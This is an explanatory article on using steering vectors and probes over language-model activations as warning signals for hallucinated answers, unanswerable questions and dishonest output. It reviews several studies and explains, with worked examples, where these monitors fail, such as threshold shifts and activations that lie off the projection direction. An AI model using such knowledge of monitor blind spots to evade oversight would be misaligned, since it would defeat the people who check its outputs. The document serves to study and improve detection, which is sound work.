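# Steering vectors as detectors of unreliable or off-distribution language model outputs

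## What is a steering vector, and how could one serve as a warning signal?

A steering vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while turning input text into output text. Researchers usually find one by running the model on two contrasting sets of texts, such as fabricated answers and accurate ones, and subtracting the average activation on the second set from the average on the first. Adding the vector to the activations while the model runs changes the model's behaviour. In this example, adding the vector can make the model fabricate more often, and subtracting it can make the model fabricate less.

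The same vector could also serve as a warning signal. If activations tend to lie further along its direction when the model is producing a bad answer, then anyone with access to the activations, such as whoever runs the model, can measure how far along it they lie and treat a high value as a warning. This would take little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway, and it would be useful because a model's wrong answers are often as fluent as its right ones. Someone who sees only the finished text cannot compute this score.

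### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer computes something from the vector at a token position and adds the result back to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After twenty layers, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything those layers have added. An addition stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Layers also copy information between token positions, so the vector at the last token of a question can carry information about the whole question. After the last layer, the model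 converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so each activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions.

Anyone who builds a score from activations has to choose a layer and a position, and the choice affects what the score measures. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for where Meta's LLaMA-2 models store whether a statement is true. They ran a model on a false statement, replaced single activations with those from a run on a true one, and checked which replacements changed the model's verdict. One influential group of activations was at the end of the statement and the full stop after it. When they took activations from the last word instead of the full stop, the largest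 differences sometimes reflected only which word it was. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

Steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) describes as the idea that high-level concepts such as honesty or toxicity correspond approximately to straight-line directions among a model's activations. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way such a direction could arise for truth. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer toy transformer on data where true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so that telling the two apart helps to predict the next token. The network first memorised individual facts and only much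 later separated true from false along a line. Their experiments on ordinary pretrained models fit the same pattern. Linear representation remains a hypothesis for concepts in general, though, and Deshpande and colleagues point to earlier work in which many concepts did not respond to steering.

### From two sets of prompts to a score

The starting material is a pair of sets of contrastive prompts, meant to differ only in the property of interest. Here the property is unreliability: an unreliable output is an answer that is wrong, that the given text does not support, or that the model gives where it should abstain. Write $h$ for an activation at the chosen layer and position. The difference in means is

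$$v = \text{mean}(h \text{ on unreliable cases}) - \text{mean}(h \text{ on reliable cases})$$

Averaging reduces random variation between prompts, and subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share. The resulting vector contains every systematic difference between the sets, which ideally is only unreliability. If the unreliable examples also happen to be longer, the vector will include length as a confound.

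Steering uses $v$ by adding a multiple of it to the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the behaviour of the first set and a negative one pushes it away. Reading leaves the activation alone and computes the projection score, which is the dot product of $h$ with $v$, divided by the length of $v$:

$$s(h) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

With the subtraction in this order, a high score is the warning sign. Some papers subtract in the opposite order (true minus false, or honest minus dishonest), which makes a low score the warning sign.

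To illustrate the arithmetic in two dimensions, suppose that activations average (4, 3) on unreliable answers and (1, −1) on reliable ones.

1. The difference in means is $v$ = (4, 3) − (1, −1) = (3, 4).
2. Its length is $\sqrt{9 + 16}$ = 5, so the direction of length one is (0.6, 0.8).
3. The unreliable mean scores 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, and the reliable mean scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.
4. Halfway between the two lies 2.3, which can serve as the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a case.
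5. A new activation (3, 2) scores 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4, so the detector flags it.

Steering by $\alpha v$ changes this score by $5\alpha$, so subtracting $v$ once takes (3, 2) to (0, −2) and lowers its score from 3.4 to −1.6. Only checking the model's output can show whether its next answer is any better. Ablation is a related operation that removes the activation's component along $v$, taking (3, 2) to (0.96, −0.72), whose score is zero.

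### Thresholds, false alarms and AUROC

Real scores scatter around the class means, and the two groups overlap. In an invented example, four unreliable answers score 5.1, 4.0, 3.4 and 1.9, and four reliable ones score 2.6, 0.2, −0.5 and −1.0. With the threshold at the midpoint, 2.3, the detector catches three of the four unreliable answers and wrongly flags one of the four reliable ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of reliable answers that it wrongly flags, is 25%. The midpoint isn't necessarily the best threshold. Raising the threshold to 3 would catch the same three answers with no false alarms, while lowering it to 1 would catch all four but still wrongly flag one reliable answer.

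Papers therefore often report AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positives caught against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so it is 0.5 for chance performance and 1 for perfect separation. The eight cases form sixteen unreliable–reliable pairs, and the unreliable answer scores higher in fifteen of them, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

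AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including impractical ones that would flag most of the good answers. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a previously chosen threshold still works. If a new task raised all eight scores by 3, the AUROC would stay at 0.94, but a threshold left at 2.3 would flag three of the four reliable answers.

### How a steering vector differs from a trained probe

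A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to predict a label. Like a projection score, a trained linear probe multiplies the activation's values by fixed weights, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. The difference-in-means method gets its weights by subtracting one average activation from another, whereas logistic regression, the most common way to train a probe, adjusts the weights step by step until they fit the labels as well as possible. The resulting direction may differ from the one that joins the two means.

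Marks and Tegmark explain why. Suppose truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature varies along another that is not at right angles to it. The unrelated feature then affects the truth score, and logistic regression tilts its direction to reduce this effect. The tilted direction classifies better but no longer points along truth. Multiplying the difference in means, $v$, by the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how activations vary within each class, produces the same tilt. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes, logistic regression finds the direction $\Sigma^{-1}v$.

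In the two-dimensional example, suppose that activations within each class have variance 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second, with no correlation. Then the corrected direction $\Sigma^{-1}v$ is (3, 1), which gives relatively more weight to the first coordinate because it varies less. The two class means are 2.9 standard deviations apart along (3, 4) and 3.6 apart along (3, 1), so the corrected direction classifies data like these better. The correction may not help on data that vary differently. Marks and Tegmark apply it only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, and otherwise use the plain difference in means. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, the plain difference transferred to new datasets about as well as trained probes did, but it did worse in the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters.

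The difference between a steering vector and a probe is partly one of vocabulary. "Steering vector" describes how a direction is used, and a probe's weights can also be used to steer. Deshpande and colleagues, for example, include a logistic-regression direction among the four kinds of steering vector they compare. Still, a direction that works well for either detection or steering may work badly for the other, a problem reflected in the title of *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026).

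### Unreliable is not the same as off-distribution

People who want a warning signal often have either of two things in mind. They may want to know that an answer is unreliable. Or they may want to know that an input or output is off-distribution, meaning unlike the data from which someone built the detector and on which they set its threshold. The second property is relative to the detector: a question can be commonplace for the language model and still be foreign to a detector whose builders used nothing but geography questions. The two properties vary independently. For a detector built from short geography questions in plain English, the four combinations look like this:

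| | Like the detector's data | Off-distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Acceptable answer** | "What is the capital of France?" The model answers "Paris". | The same question with every word spelled backwards. The model still answers "Paris". |
| **Unreliable answer** | "What is the capital of Australia?" The model answers "Sydney". | A request for the side effects of a drug that does not exist. The model invents a list. |

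A perfect detector of unreliable answers flags the bottom row, and a perfect detector of off-distribution cases flags the right-hand column. The two give the same result for France and the invented drug, but different results for the other two cases. Testing a detector only on ordinary questions answered well and bizarre ones answered badly therefore can't show which kind it is.

Many errors fall in the Sydney cell, as far as measures of certainty can show. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model had the correct knowledge and measured how certain it was of its answer. They found that models sometimes gave wrong answers with high certainty despite having the knowledge. In *HACK* (2025), between 9% and 43% of wrong answers to questions where the model had the right knowledge came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompts and the way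 of measuring certainty. Many correct answers came with low certainty. Certainty is not the same as familiarity, but a search for signs of strangeness or hesitation would probably miss these high-certainty errors.

The confusion between off-distribution inputs and unreliable outputs predates steering vectors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, studied runtime monitors, which are components meant to discard a neural network's unsafe predictions before they do harm. Ranking monitors by how well they spot unfamiliar inputs did not identify the one that was best at catching errors, so they argue for judging monitors by how well they catch errors. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticize methods based on a classifier's uncertainty for the reverse mistake of treating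 an uncertain input as an off-distribution one. For models that generate text, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) separates the task of spotting unfamiliar inputs from that of choosing which outputs are good enough to show. Perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under the model) was a reasonable guide to quality on familiar inputs, but on shifted inputs it worked much better when combined with a score for unfamiliarity. The two signals can therefore complement each other, which is a good reason to measure each separately before combining them.

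A projection score can miss an activation that is far from both classes. In the two-dimensional example, the activation (41, −31) scores 41 × 0.6 − 31 × 0.8 = −0.2, the same as the average reliable answer, even though it is far from both classes. This happens because it differs from that average only at right angles to the projection direction. Detecting it requires a different measure, such as Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean of reference data scaled by how much those data vary in each direction.

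### Where the method came from

The term "steering vector" goes back at least to Subramani and colleagues, who in 2022 used gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical search, to find vectors that made a model produce chosen sentences. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called activation addition that doesn't need this search. It runs the model on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at a chosen layer, scales the difference, and adds it to the model's activations while the model processes a new prompt. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model whose activations have 1,600 numbers each, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

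Two months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, treated reading and control as two parts of one programme. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) keeps this division. Zou and colleagues usually collect activations for many pairs of stimuli and take the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. They score a new activation by its dot product with that direction. They used a direction for honesty to classify whether a model had been instructed to be honest or dishonest, with over 90% accuracy on held-out cases.

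Zou and colleagues then built an early version of the warning signal. For each token, they flipped the sign of the honesty score, so that high values meant dishonesty, and summed the result over the middle 20 layers. The total rose on deliberate falsehoods and hallucinations, although the examples looked unlike the material from which they had extracted the direction. It also rose when the model was only writing about the consequences of lying. They present the detector through worked examples and leave a full evaluation to later research, so they report no false-positive rate.

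Marks and Tegmark studied truth more systematically in work from the same month. They wrote datasets of simple statements, such as which country a city is in or which of two numbers is larger, along with negated and opposite versions. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, directions found using only number comparisons separated true from false Spanish–English translations with over 95% accuracy. The wording of the number sentences alone seems unlikely to explain that result. But the researchers supplied the statements, which were uncontroversial, and they acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". They also did not study whether a model's own answers were correct, which a detector of unreliable output has to judge.

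Most later papers use the form of steering vector that contrastive activation addition introduced. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023; often cited as Rimsky et al., 2024) replaced Turner's single pair of prompts with hundreds of pairs. Each pair is one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters appended, and the vector is the average difference between the activations at the letter. One of the paper's seven behaviours was hallucination, for which GPT-4 wrote the questions. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the hallucinated option on 50 held-out questions was 0.54 without steering, 0.78 with the vector added and 0.42 with it subtracted. Larger multiples of the vector damaged the quality of free-form text.

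That is good evidence that a direction built from hallucinated and factual answers can change how often a model picks the hallucinated one. But the paper is about steering and does not test whether the vector's projection score could have identified the bad answers in advance. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) builds a set of candidate directions by difference in means, from questions that a model has the information to answer and questions that it does not, and uses one of them as a detector.

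## How well do such directions flag unanswerable questions and wrong answers?

The most direct test so far is in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, where Lavi, Milo and Geva use the same vector to steer a model and to score its inputs. Their task is extractive question answering, in which the model gets a passage and a question and should answer only from the passage. One of their passages places Norman architecture in England between the Anglo-Saxon and Early Gothic periods. The question "What architecture type came after Early Gothic?" seems answerable from that passage but isn't. A model that answers anyway gives an unreliable output in the sense used here, even if it happens to remember the right answer, because the passage does not support it.

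### Choosing a direction by how well it steers

The prompt tells the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage does not contain the answer. From there the method has four steps.

1. **Candidates.** A few formatting tokens stand between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply. At each of these positions, and at every layer, Lavi and colleagues compute the difference in means between unanswerable and answerable questions. By then the model has processed the whole passage and question but has not started to answer.
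2. **Selection.** They add each candidate to the activations at its own layer and position, using a separate validation set, and record the probability $p$ that the reply begins with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". A candidate's steering score is the average of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the candidate with the highest score wins.
3. **Projection.** They compute the projection score of each new question on the winning direction.
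4. **Threshold.** They take the threshold whose point on the receiver operating characteristic curve comes closest to the ideal of 100% caught and no false alarms.

The second step is unusual because Lavi and colleagues choose the candidate direction that pushes the model hardest towards abstaining, and only then check whether it separates the two classes. The more obvious choice would be the candidate that best separates the classes on the validation set. Their procedure picked layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct for every dataset, and layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B-IT. Adding the scores of the two best directions improved the results by less than one point.

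They ran the method on four datasets. SQuAD 2.0 has Wikipedia passages with unanswerable questions that look plausible. RepLiQA uses invented documents about things that are not on the web, so a model can't answer from memory. Natural Questions has real users' questions, which become unanswerable when a similar paragraph from the same article replaces the right one. MuSiQue has questions that need facts from several paragraphs, and in the unanswerable versions a similar paragraph replaces at least one of these. Each dataset supplied 1,200 examples for building directions, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing, half of them unanswerable.

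### Results on familiar and unfamiliar datasets

The study's main measure is F1, which combines recall ($R$), the share of unanswerable questions that the detector flags, and precision ($P$), the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, so it is high only if both are high. Lavi and colleagues compute F1 for each class and average the two scores.

When the test questions came from the same dataset as the direction, the average F1 was 83.7 for Llama and 82.4 for Gemma. A logistic-regression probe did somewhat better, at 86.5 and 87.8. Both methods caught more unanswerable questions than simply prompting the model to abstain. For example, the SQuAD direction in Llama caught 80% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions and wrongly flagged 15% of the answerable ones.

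The order reversed on datasets that were not used to build the detector. The probe's recall fell by an average of 30.2%, and the direction's by only 7.4%. This is the study's main argument for the simpler method, but recall is risky to rely on here because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. Something close to that happened on MuSiQue. The table shows four of the transfers in Llama, with the original threshold and with one that Lavi and colleagues reset on the new dataset.

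| Direction from | Tested on | Unanswerable caught, original threshold | Answerable wrongly flagged, original threshold | Unanswerable caught, reset threshold | Answerable wrongly flagged, reset threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | RepLiQA | 90.5% | 7.1% | 92.0% | 9.1% |
| SQuAD | MuSiQue | 97.9% | 83.6% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD | 18.5% | 0.4% | 78.1% | 13.0% |
| Natural Questions | MuSiQue | 96.0% | 71.8% | 95.8% | 70.7% |

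With the threshold from SQuAD, the detector flagged almost every MuSiQue question, whether or not the paragraphs answered it. With the threshold from MuSiQue, it flagged almost no SQuAD questions. Both failures occurred because MuSiQue questions generally score higher, so a threshold that suits one dataset is too low or too high for the other. The average recall loss of 7.4% partly hides this, because recall rose when the detector moved to MuSiQue and collapsed when it moved away. On F1, the direction beat the probe on the other three datasets but lost to it by 8.4 to 12.2 points on MuSiQue.

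Resetting the threshold recovered most of the lost performance. Over all combinations of source and test data, the average F1 rose from 72.6 to 82.3, and directions from other datasets ended up only 2.6% behind directions from the same dataset. So a direction from one dataset can rank another dataset's questions quite well, even where the threshold has to change. The reset failed in at least one case, where the direction from Natural Questions still flagged 71% of MuSiQue's answerable questions in Llama.

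Resetting the threshold also requires 800 labelled examples from the new dataset, and someone who has those could use them to build a new direction instead. Lavi and colleagues found that the recalibrated direction was significantly more accurate than the probe in 21 of 24 transfers, but they did not reset the probe's threshold as well, so the comparison is uneven. With both thresholds left unchanged, which is a fairer comparison, the direction was significantly more accurate in 14 of the 24, still a respectable result for a method that only subtracts two averages.

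### Questions without a passage

Lavi and colleagues also tested the same directions on questions that are unanswerable for other reasons. SelfAware includes questions that have no settled answer, for instance because they are philosophical or a matter of taste. CREPE contains questions from online forums that rest on a false assumption. With their original thresholds, the directions did badly on both, with F1 between 46 and 57 on SelfAware and between 36 and 46 on CREPE. Resetting the thresholds with labelled data raised F1 to 71–79 on SelfAware and 59–62 on CREPE. Random guessing between two equally common classes would score about 50, so the CREPE result is still weak. This seems unsurprising, because a CREPE question contains a false assumption rather than a gap in information, and the model has to use its own knowledge to detect it.

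### What went wrong in the errors

Lavi and colleagues manually reviewed 100 of the detector's mistakes, 50 from SQuAD and 50 from Natural Questions. They attributed 53 to the direction itself. In another 26, the dataset's label was wrong. For example, the dataset marks "Where is the ileum located in the body?" as unanswerable, although the passage describes the ileum as the last part of the small intestine. In 12 others, the passage contained the answer but didn't clearly link it to the question. Six examples had confusing grammar, and three made sense only with the article's title, which the prompt left out.

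This suggests that the true error rate is lower than the measured one, but by an unknown amount, because the audit covered only the detector's apparent mistakes. If the labels are often wrong, some of the detector's apparent successes must be mistakes too, and an audit that checks only failures can only raise the score.

### What does the unanswerability direction measure?

When Lavi and colleagues added the direction at their strongest setting, the models abstained on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones. Subtracting the direction reduced abstention to 19.4% on unanswerable questions and 2.0% on answerable ones.

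The direction might represent, roughly, that the passage lacks the answer, which the model then uses to decide what to say, or it might represent a readiness to say "unanswerable". The steering result fits both readings, because a model would abstain on an answerable question if steering made it wrongly register the answer as missing or if steering pushed it directly towards saying "unanswerable".

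The second reading is a serious possibility because of how the direction was chosen. The selection step favors the candidate that most raises the probability of "un", using activations from just before the reply, under a prompt that asks for that word. The score did catch more unanswerable questions than the models declined when asked to, so it can't merely repeat the model's final verdict. But it could still measure how ready the model is to say "un". A model that gives "un" a probability of 30% will usually answer, and a detector with a low enough threshold could still flag the question.

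The study therefore lacks a comparison with the probability of "un" itself, which anyone can get from the model's output without looking at activations. Its prompt-based baselines use only the finished reply. If the raw probability separated the classes as well as the projection score did, the direction would be an indirect measure of uncertainty already visible in the output. If it did worse, the activations would contain information about the passage that doesn't reach the output. The difference matters most when the model is about to answer confidently from a passage that doesn't support the answer, since that is when a warning is worth having.

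The score is computed before the model answers, so it cannot be used to detect a wrong answer to an answerable question, whatever the direction measures. It will also flag an unanswerable question even when the model goes on to decline it properly. Detecting wrong answers requires activations from the answer.

### Right and wrong answers supplied by a dataset

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how those activations separate correct from incorrect answers in 11 models. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) examines how much of a trained probe's success comes from the difference in means alone. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tests probes on models compressed to 4 bits per weight so that they can run on an ordinary graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

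In the main experiments of all three, the researchers take both the question and the answer from a dataset instead of having the model write the answer. They run the model over both and record the activation at the last token. Each dataset pairs correct and incorrect text, so the labels are known in advance and the classes are close to equal in size. All three use TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions chosen because people often answer them with a common misconception. The other datasets include HaluEval, whose false answers a language model wrote, and FEVER, which has claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes.

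| Study | Models | Difference in means, AUROC | Trained linear probe, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cho and colleagues | 11, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters | 0.72–0.91 | 0.80–0.97 |
| Lee and colleagues | 3, with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.834 on average | 0.952 on average |
| Aiersilan | 3, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 4-bit weights | not tested | 0.904–1.000 |

These scores are high, but some of Aiersilan's are weaker evidence than they appear. The perfect scores come from a synthetic dataset that builds 400 items from 78 facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, so most facts must occur in both the training and the test data. The figures also come from the best of about 30 layers. On HaluEval, the probes reached at least 0.997, but a much cruder signal from the first layer (how widely the model spreads its attention) already scored between 0.87 and 0.94, which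 suggests that those true and false answers are easy to tell apart. The TruthfulQA results, from 0.904 to 0.915 for linear probes, are probably more informative. They show that probes still work well on compressed models, but without a full-precision run on the same data, it's impossible to say how much compression lowers the scores.

### How far two averages go

Cho and colleagues make the strongest case for simple methods. Their detector computes the average activation for correct answers and the average for incorrect ones, and asks which of the two a new activation is closer to. This is nearly the same thing as a projection score. Write $\mu_u$ and $\mu_r$ for the averages on unreliable and reliable answers, $v$ for their difference, and $m$ for the projection score halfway between them. Then

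$$\lVert h-\mu_r\rVert^2-\lVert h-\mu_u\rVert^2 = 2\lVert v\rVert\,\bigl(s(h)-m\bigr)$$

The left side is positive when $h$ is closer to the unreliable average, and the right side is positive when the score of $h$ exceeds the midpoint. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation (3, 2) has squared distances of 13 and 2 from the two averages, and their difference, 11, equals 2 × 5 × (3.4 − 2.3).

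Before measuring distances, Cho and colleagues usually reduce the activations to a few dimensions with partial least squares, which looks for the directions that vary most closely with the labels. On TruthfulQA, every model did best with two to eight dimensions. With GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32, presumably because the extra dimensions mostly gave the classifier noise to fit. With up to eight dimensions, comparing distances to one average per class did about as well as logistic regression and several more flexible classifiers, usually within 0.02. Using two or three averages per class did slightly worse, which suggests that each class forms a single cluster.

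From this they conclude that two averages suffice. That is true within the reduced space, but the probe in that comparison was also limited to the reduced space. A probe with access to the full activation did better, reaching 0.97 compared with 0.919 for the two averages in Llama-3.2-3B, and 0.94 compared with 0.891 in Qwen2-7B. The reduction is also a form of training, because partial least squares uses the labels. The plain difference in means, without this reduction, had an AUROC of 0.72–0.91.

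The clearer advantage of averages is that they need few examples. In GPT-2, scoring answers by their distance to two averages gave an AUROC of 0.60 with five labelled answers, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. Cho and colleagues describe the result for 25 as 90% of the full-data AUROC, but chance alone gives 0.5, and 25 examples cover about 70% of the distance from chance to the full-data result. In Qwen2-7B, 25 examples gave 0.78 and 400 gave 0.907, compared with 0.894 for logistic regression in the same reduced space. An average is easier to estimate than a boundary, so there is little reason to train anything more elaborate on a small set of labelled answers.

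The same study also shows that a direction can work well for detection but have little effect when used for steering. Cho and colleagues took the probe's direction in Qwen2-7B, which had an AUROC of 0.94, and added it while the model answered held-out questions. The error rate went from 61% with the strongest push one way to 52% with the strongest push the other way. Random directions changed it by less than one percentage point, so the effect is real, but it is far smaller than the effect of Lavi and colleagues' direction on abstention.

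### When correcting for covariance helps

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the plain projection score reached an AUROC of 0.834 and a trained probe reached 0.952, both averaged over three models and three datasets. When they removed the component along the difference in means and trained a new probe on what was left, its AUROC dropped to 0.499, which is chance, so the gap does not appear to come from a second, separate signal in the rest of the activation.

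The two findings seem to conflict. If one direction carries the entire signal, why does reading off that direction recover only part of it?

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, that the unreliable answers average (1, 0) and the reliable ones (0, 0), and that both coordinates vary with variance 1 within each class. The difference in means is $v$ = (1, 0), so the projection score is just the first coordinate. The second has the same average in both classes and is useless on its own. Now suppose that the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8 within each class. Then the second one reveals much of the noise in the first, and subtracting a share of it makes the classes easier to tell apart:

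$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}v\;\propto\;(1,\,-0.8)$$

Along $v$, the two averages are one standard deviation apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.76 if the scatter is Gaussian. Along $\Sigma^{-1}v$, they are 1.67 standard deviations apart, which raises the AUROC to 0.88. Deleting the first coordinate leaves no difference to detect.

The direction $\Sigma^{-1}v$ is the corrected one from Marks and Tegmark's argument, and the score along it is the covariance-corrected score, $s_\Sigma(h) = h\cdot\Sigma^{-1}v$.

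The example also shows why the drop to 0.499 is weak evidence that the model represents hallucination along a single direction. Removing the component along the difference in means makes the two class averages in the training data equal, and a linear probe fitted to classes with equal averages does best with all its weights at zero. Its performance would therefore fall to about chance in any dataset. A small neural network provides better evidence, because it could have used a more complicated pattern in the full activations. It did no better than the linear probe in any of the nine combinations of model and dataset, with differences of at most 0.002.

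The practical difficulty lies in estimating $\Sigma$. An activation with 4,000 numbers has a covariance matrix with about 8 million distinct entries, and Lee and colleagues' datasets contain between 4,135 and 20,000 examples. In an estimate from so little data, some directions seem to have almost no variance purely by accident, and inverting the matrix gives exactly those directions enormous weight. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

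$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\Sigma + \lambda c\, I$$

Here $c$ sets the overall scale. Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the correction and leaves the plain projection, up to scale, while $\lambda = 0$ applies the correction in full, including its noise. With a standard rule for choosing $\lambda$, the corrected score reached 0.920, which closes about 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights reached 0.952. Rescaling the activations so that every direction had equal variance before fitting the same regression lowered its result to 0.790.

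The correction beats plain projection when the noise is strongly correlated across coordinates and there is enough data, or enough shrinkage, to estimate it. It adds little after a method like partial least squares has already found the useful dimensions. In Cho and colleagues' eight-dimensional space for Qwen2-7B, the corrected and uncorrected scores both had an AUROC of 0.913. Lee and colleagues' comparison between 0.834 and 0.920 was made within one dataset at a time, so it does not test whether the correction still helps on data with different noise. They describe folds that balance the labels but do not mention keeping all the answers to a question together, so some of the trained methods' lead could come from test questions that also appeared in training.

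Their other refinement, averaging the probes from the five best layers, raised the average from 0.952 to 0.954. Its main use is that the user doesn't have to know which layer is best. Using only the middle layer gave 0.941.

### Are the comparisons with semantic entropy fair?

The main rivals to these detectors don't look at a single activation. They ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. Semantic entropy is the best known. It samples a number of answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

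$$-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Five answers that all say "Sydney" give an entropy of 0, and a split of three to two gives 0.67. A high value is the warning sign. The method needs no labelled examples, but it needs several generations for each question and a second model to compare their meanings, whereas a projection score comes almost free.

In Aiersilan's comparison, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.904 and no sampling method exceeded 0.541, but no sampling method could have done well in this experiment. Each question appears twice, once with a true answer from the dataset and once with a false one. A sampling method draws new answers from the question alone, so apart from random variation it gives both versions the same score. Its expected AUROC is therefore 0.5, however good it is at spotting questions that the model will get wrong. The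 probe's input includes the answer being scored. The gap is therefore not evidence of a defect in sampling, and Aiersilan, who acknowledges the mismatch, does not treat it as one. He tested agreement between five answers, and INSIDE, which measures how widely the activations of ten sampled answers spread out, but did not test semantic entropy.

Similar doubts apply to Cho and colleagues, who did test semantic entropy, with five samples per prompt. On TruthfulQA it scored between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models, while the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. The average entropy was 0.115 for incorrect answers and 0.060 for correct ones, so it must have depended on something besides the question, but they don't explain how they matched the samples to the supplied answers. TruthfulQA is also close to the worst case for semantic entropy, because a model that has learned a misconception may repeat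 it in all five samples, which makes the entropy zero.

Cho and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with P(True), the probability that a model replies "yes" when asked whether a given answer is correct. Like a projection score, P(True) can take the supplied answer into account. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, P(True) scored 0.48, no better than chance, while the distance to two averages scored 0.93. In another of their comparisons, the same model's P(True) reached 0.64. On three more ordinary datasets, covering science questions, common sense and the FEVER claims, the difference nearly disappeared, with P(True) scoring 0.93–0.95 and the averages 0.91–0.97. They therefore claim an advantage only on questions that invite misconceptions.

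That limited advantage could still be valuable, since confident errors are the ones that other methods miss. But unlike P(True), the averages were learned from labelled examples from each dataset. Without such examples, an operator would have to use a direction learned from another dataset, and for wrong answers these directions often perform near chance.

Lee and colleagues also put some competing detectors at a disadvantage by testing them outside their intended use. Several, such as INSIDE and TSV (a vector trained to separate true and false answers), were designed for a model's own output, and Lee and colleagues state that the resulting low scores don't call the published ones into question. Lavi and colleagues compare their direction only with prompts and a probe, so their study doesn't show how it compares with semantic entropy.

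A fair comparison would take answers the model wrote itself, mark each one right or wrong, and compute both kinds of score for the same answers. None of the four studies does this.

### When the model writes the answer itself

Lee and colleagues ran one small pilot in that setting. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the 817 TruthfulQA questions, giving 447 factual answers and 370 hallucinated ones, and they scored these with the direction they had built from supplied answers. The direction reached an AUROC of 0.477, slightly below the chance level of 0.5, whereas a probe at the best layer had reached 0.943 on supplied answers.

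With that many answers, random variation would move a useless detector's score by about 0.02 either way, so 0.477 is indistinguishable from chance. The difference in means for the model's own answers was also nearly perpendicular to the one for supplied answers (cosine −0.095). A direction built from the model's own answers might work, but the pilot does not report how well one would do, and it covers only one model and one dataset. Still, the high scores on supplied answers can't be taken as estimates of how well the same detector would do in use.

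Why the two differ so much is unclear. The direction may partly detect that a supplied false answer is text the model would not have produced, a cue that is absent when the model wrote the false answer itself. This cue can't simply be improbable wording, because perplexity, which measures that, averaged only 0.533 in Lee and colleagues' main experiments. Another possibility is that the errors themselves differ, since the supplied ones are those the dataset's makers thought of and the model's own are those it failed to avoid.

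The unanswerability detector does not have this problem, because it uses activations from just before the model starts to answer, a point that occurs in every real conversation. Its scores of 82 to 84 are less impressive than an AUROC of 0.95 and concern a narrower failure, but Lavi and colleagues obtained them under conditions much closer to actual use.

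## Does a direction that steers behaviour also detect it?

Lavi and colleagues' unanswerability direction worked well for both steering and detection, whereas Cho and colleagues' probe direction detected well but steered only weakly. Anyone who uses a steering vector as a detector assumes that Lavi and colleagues' result is typical. The reasoning is that if pushing activations along a direction produces a behaviour, activations should also lie further along that direction when the behaviour occurs without steering.

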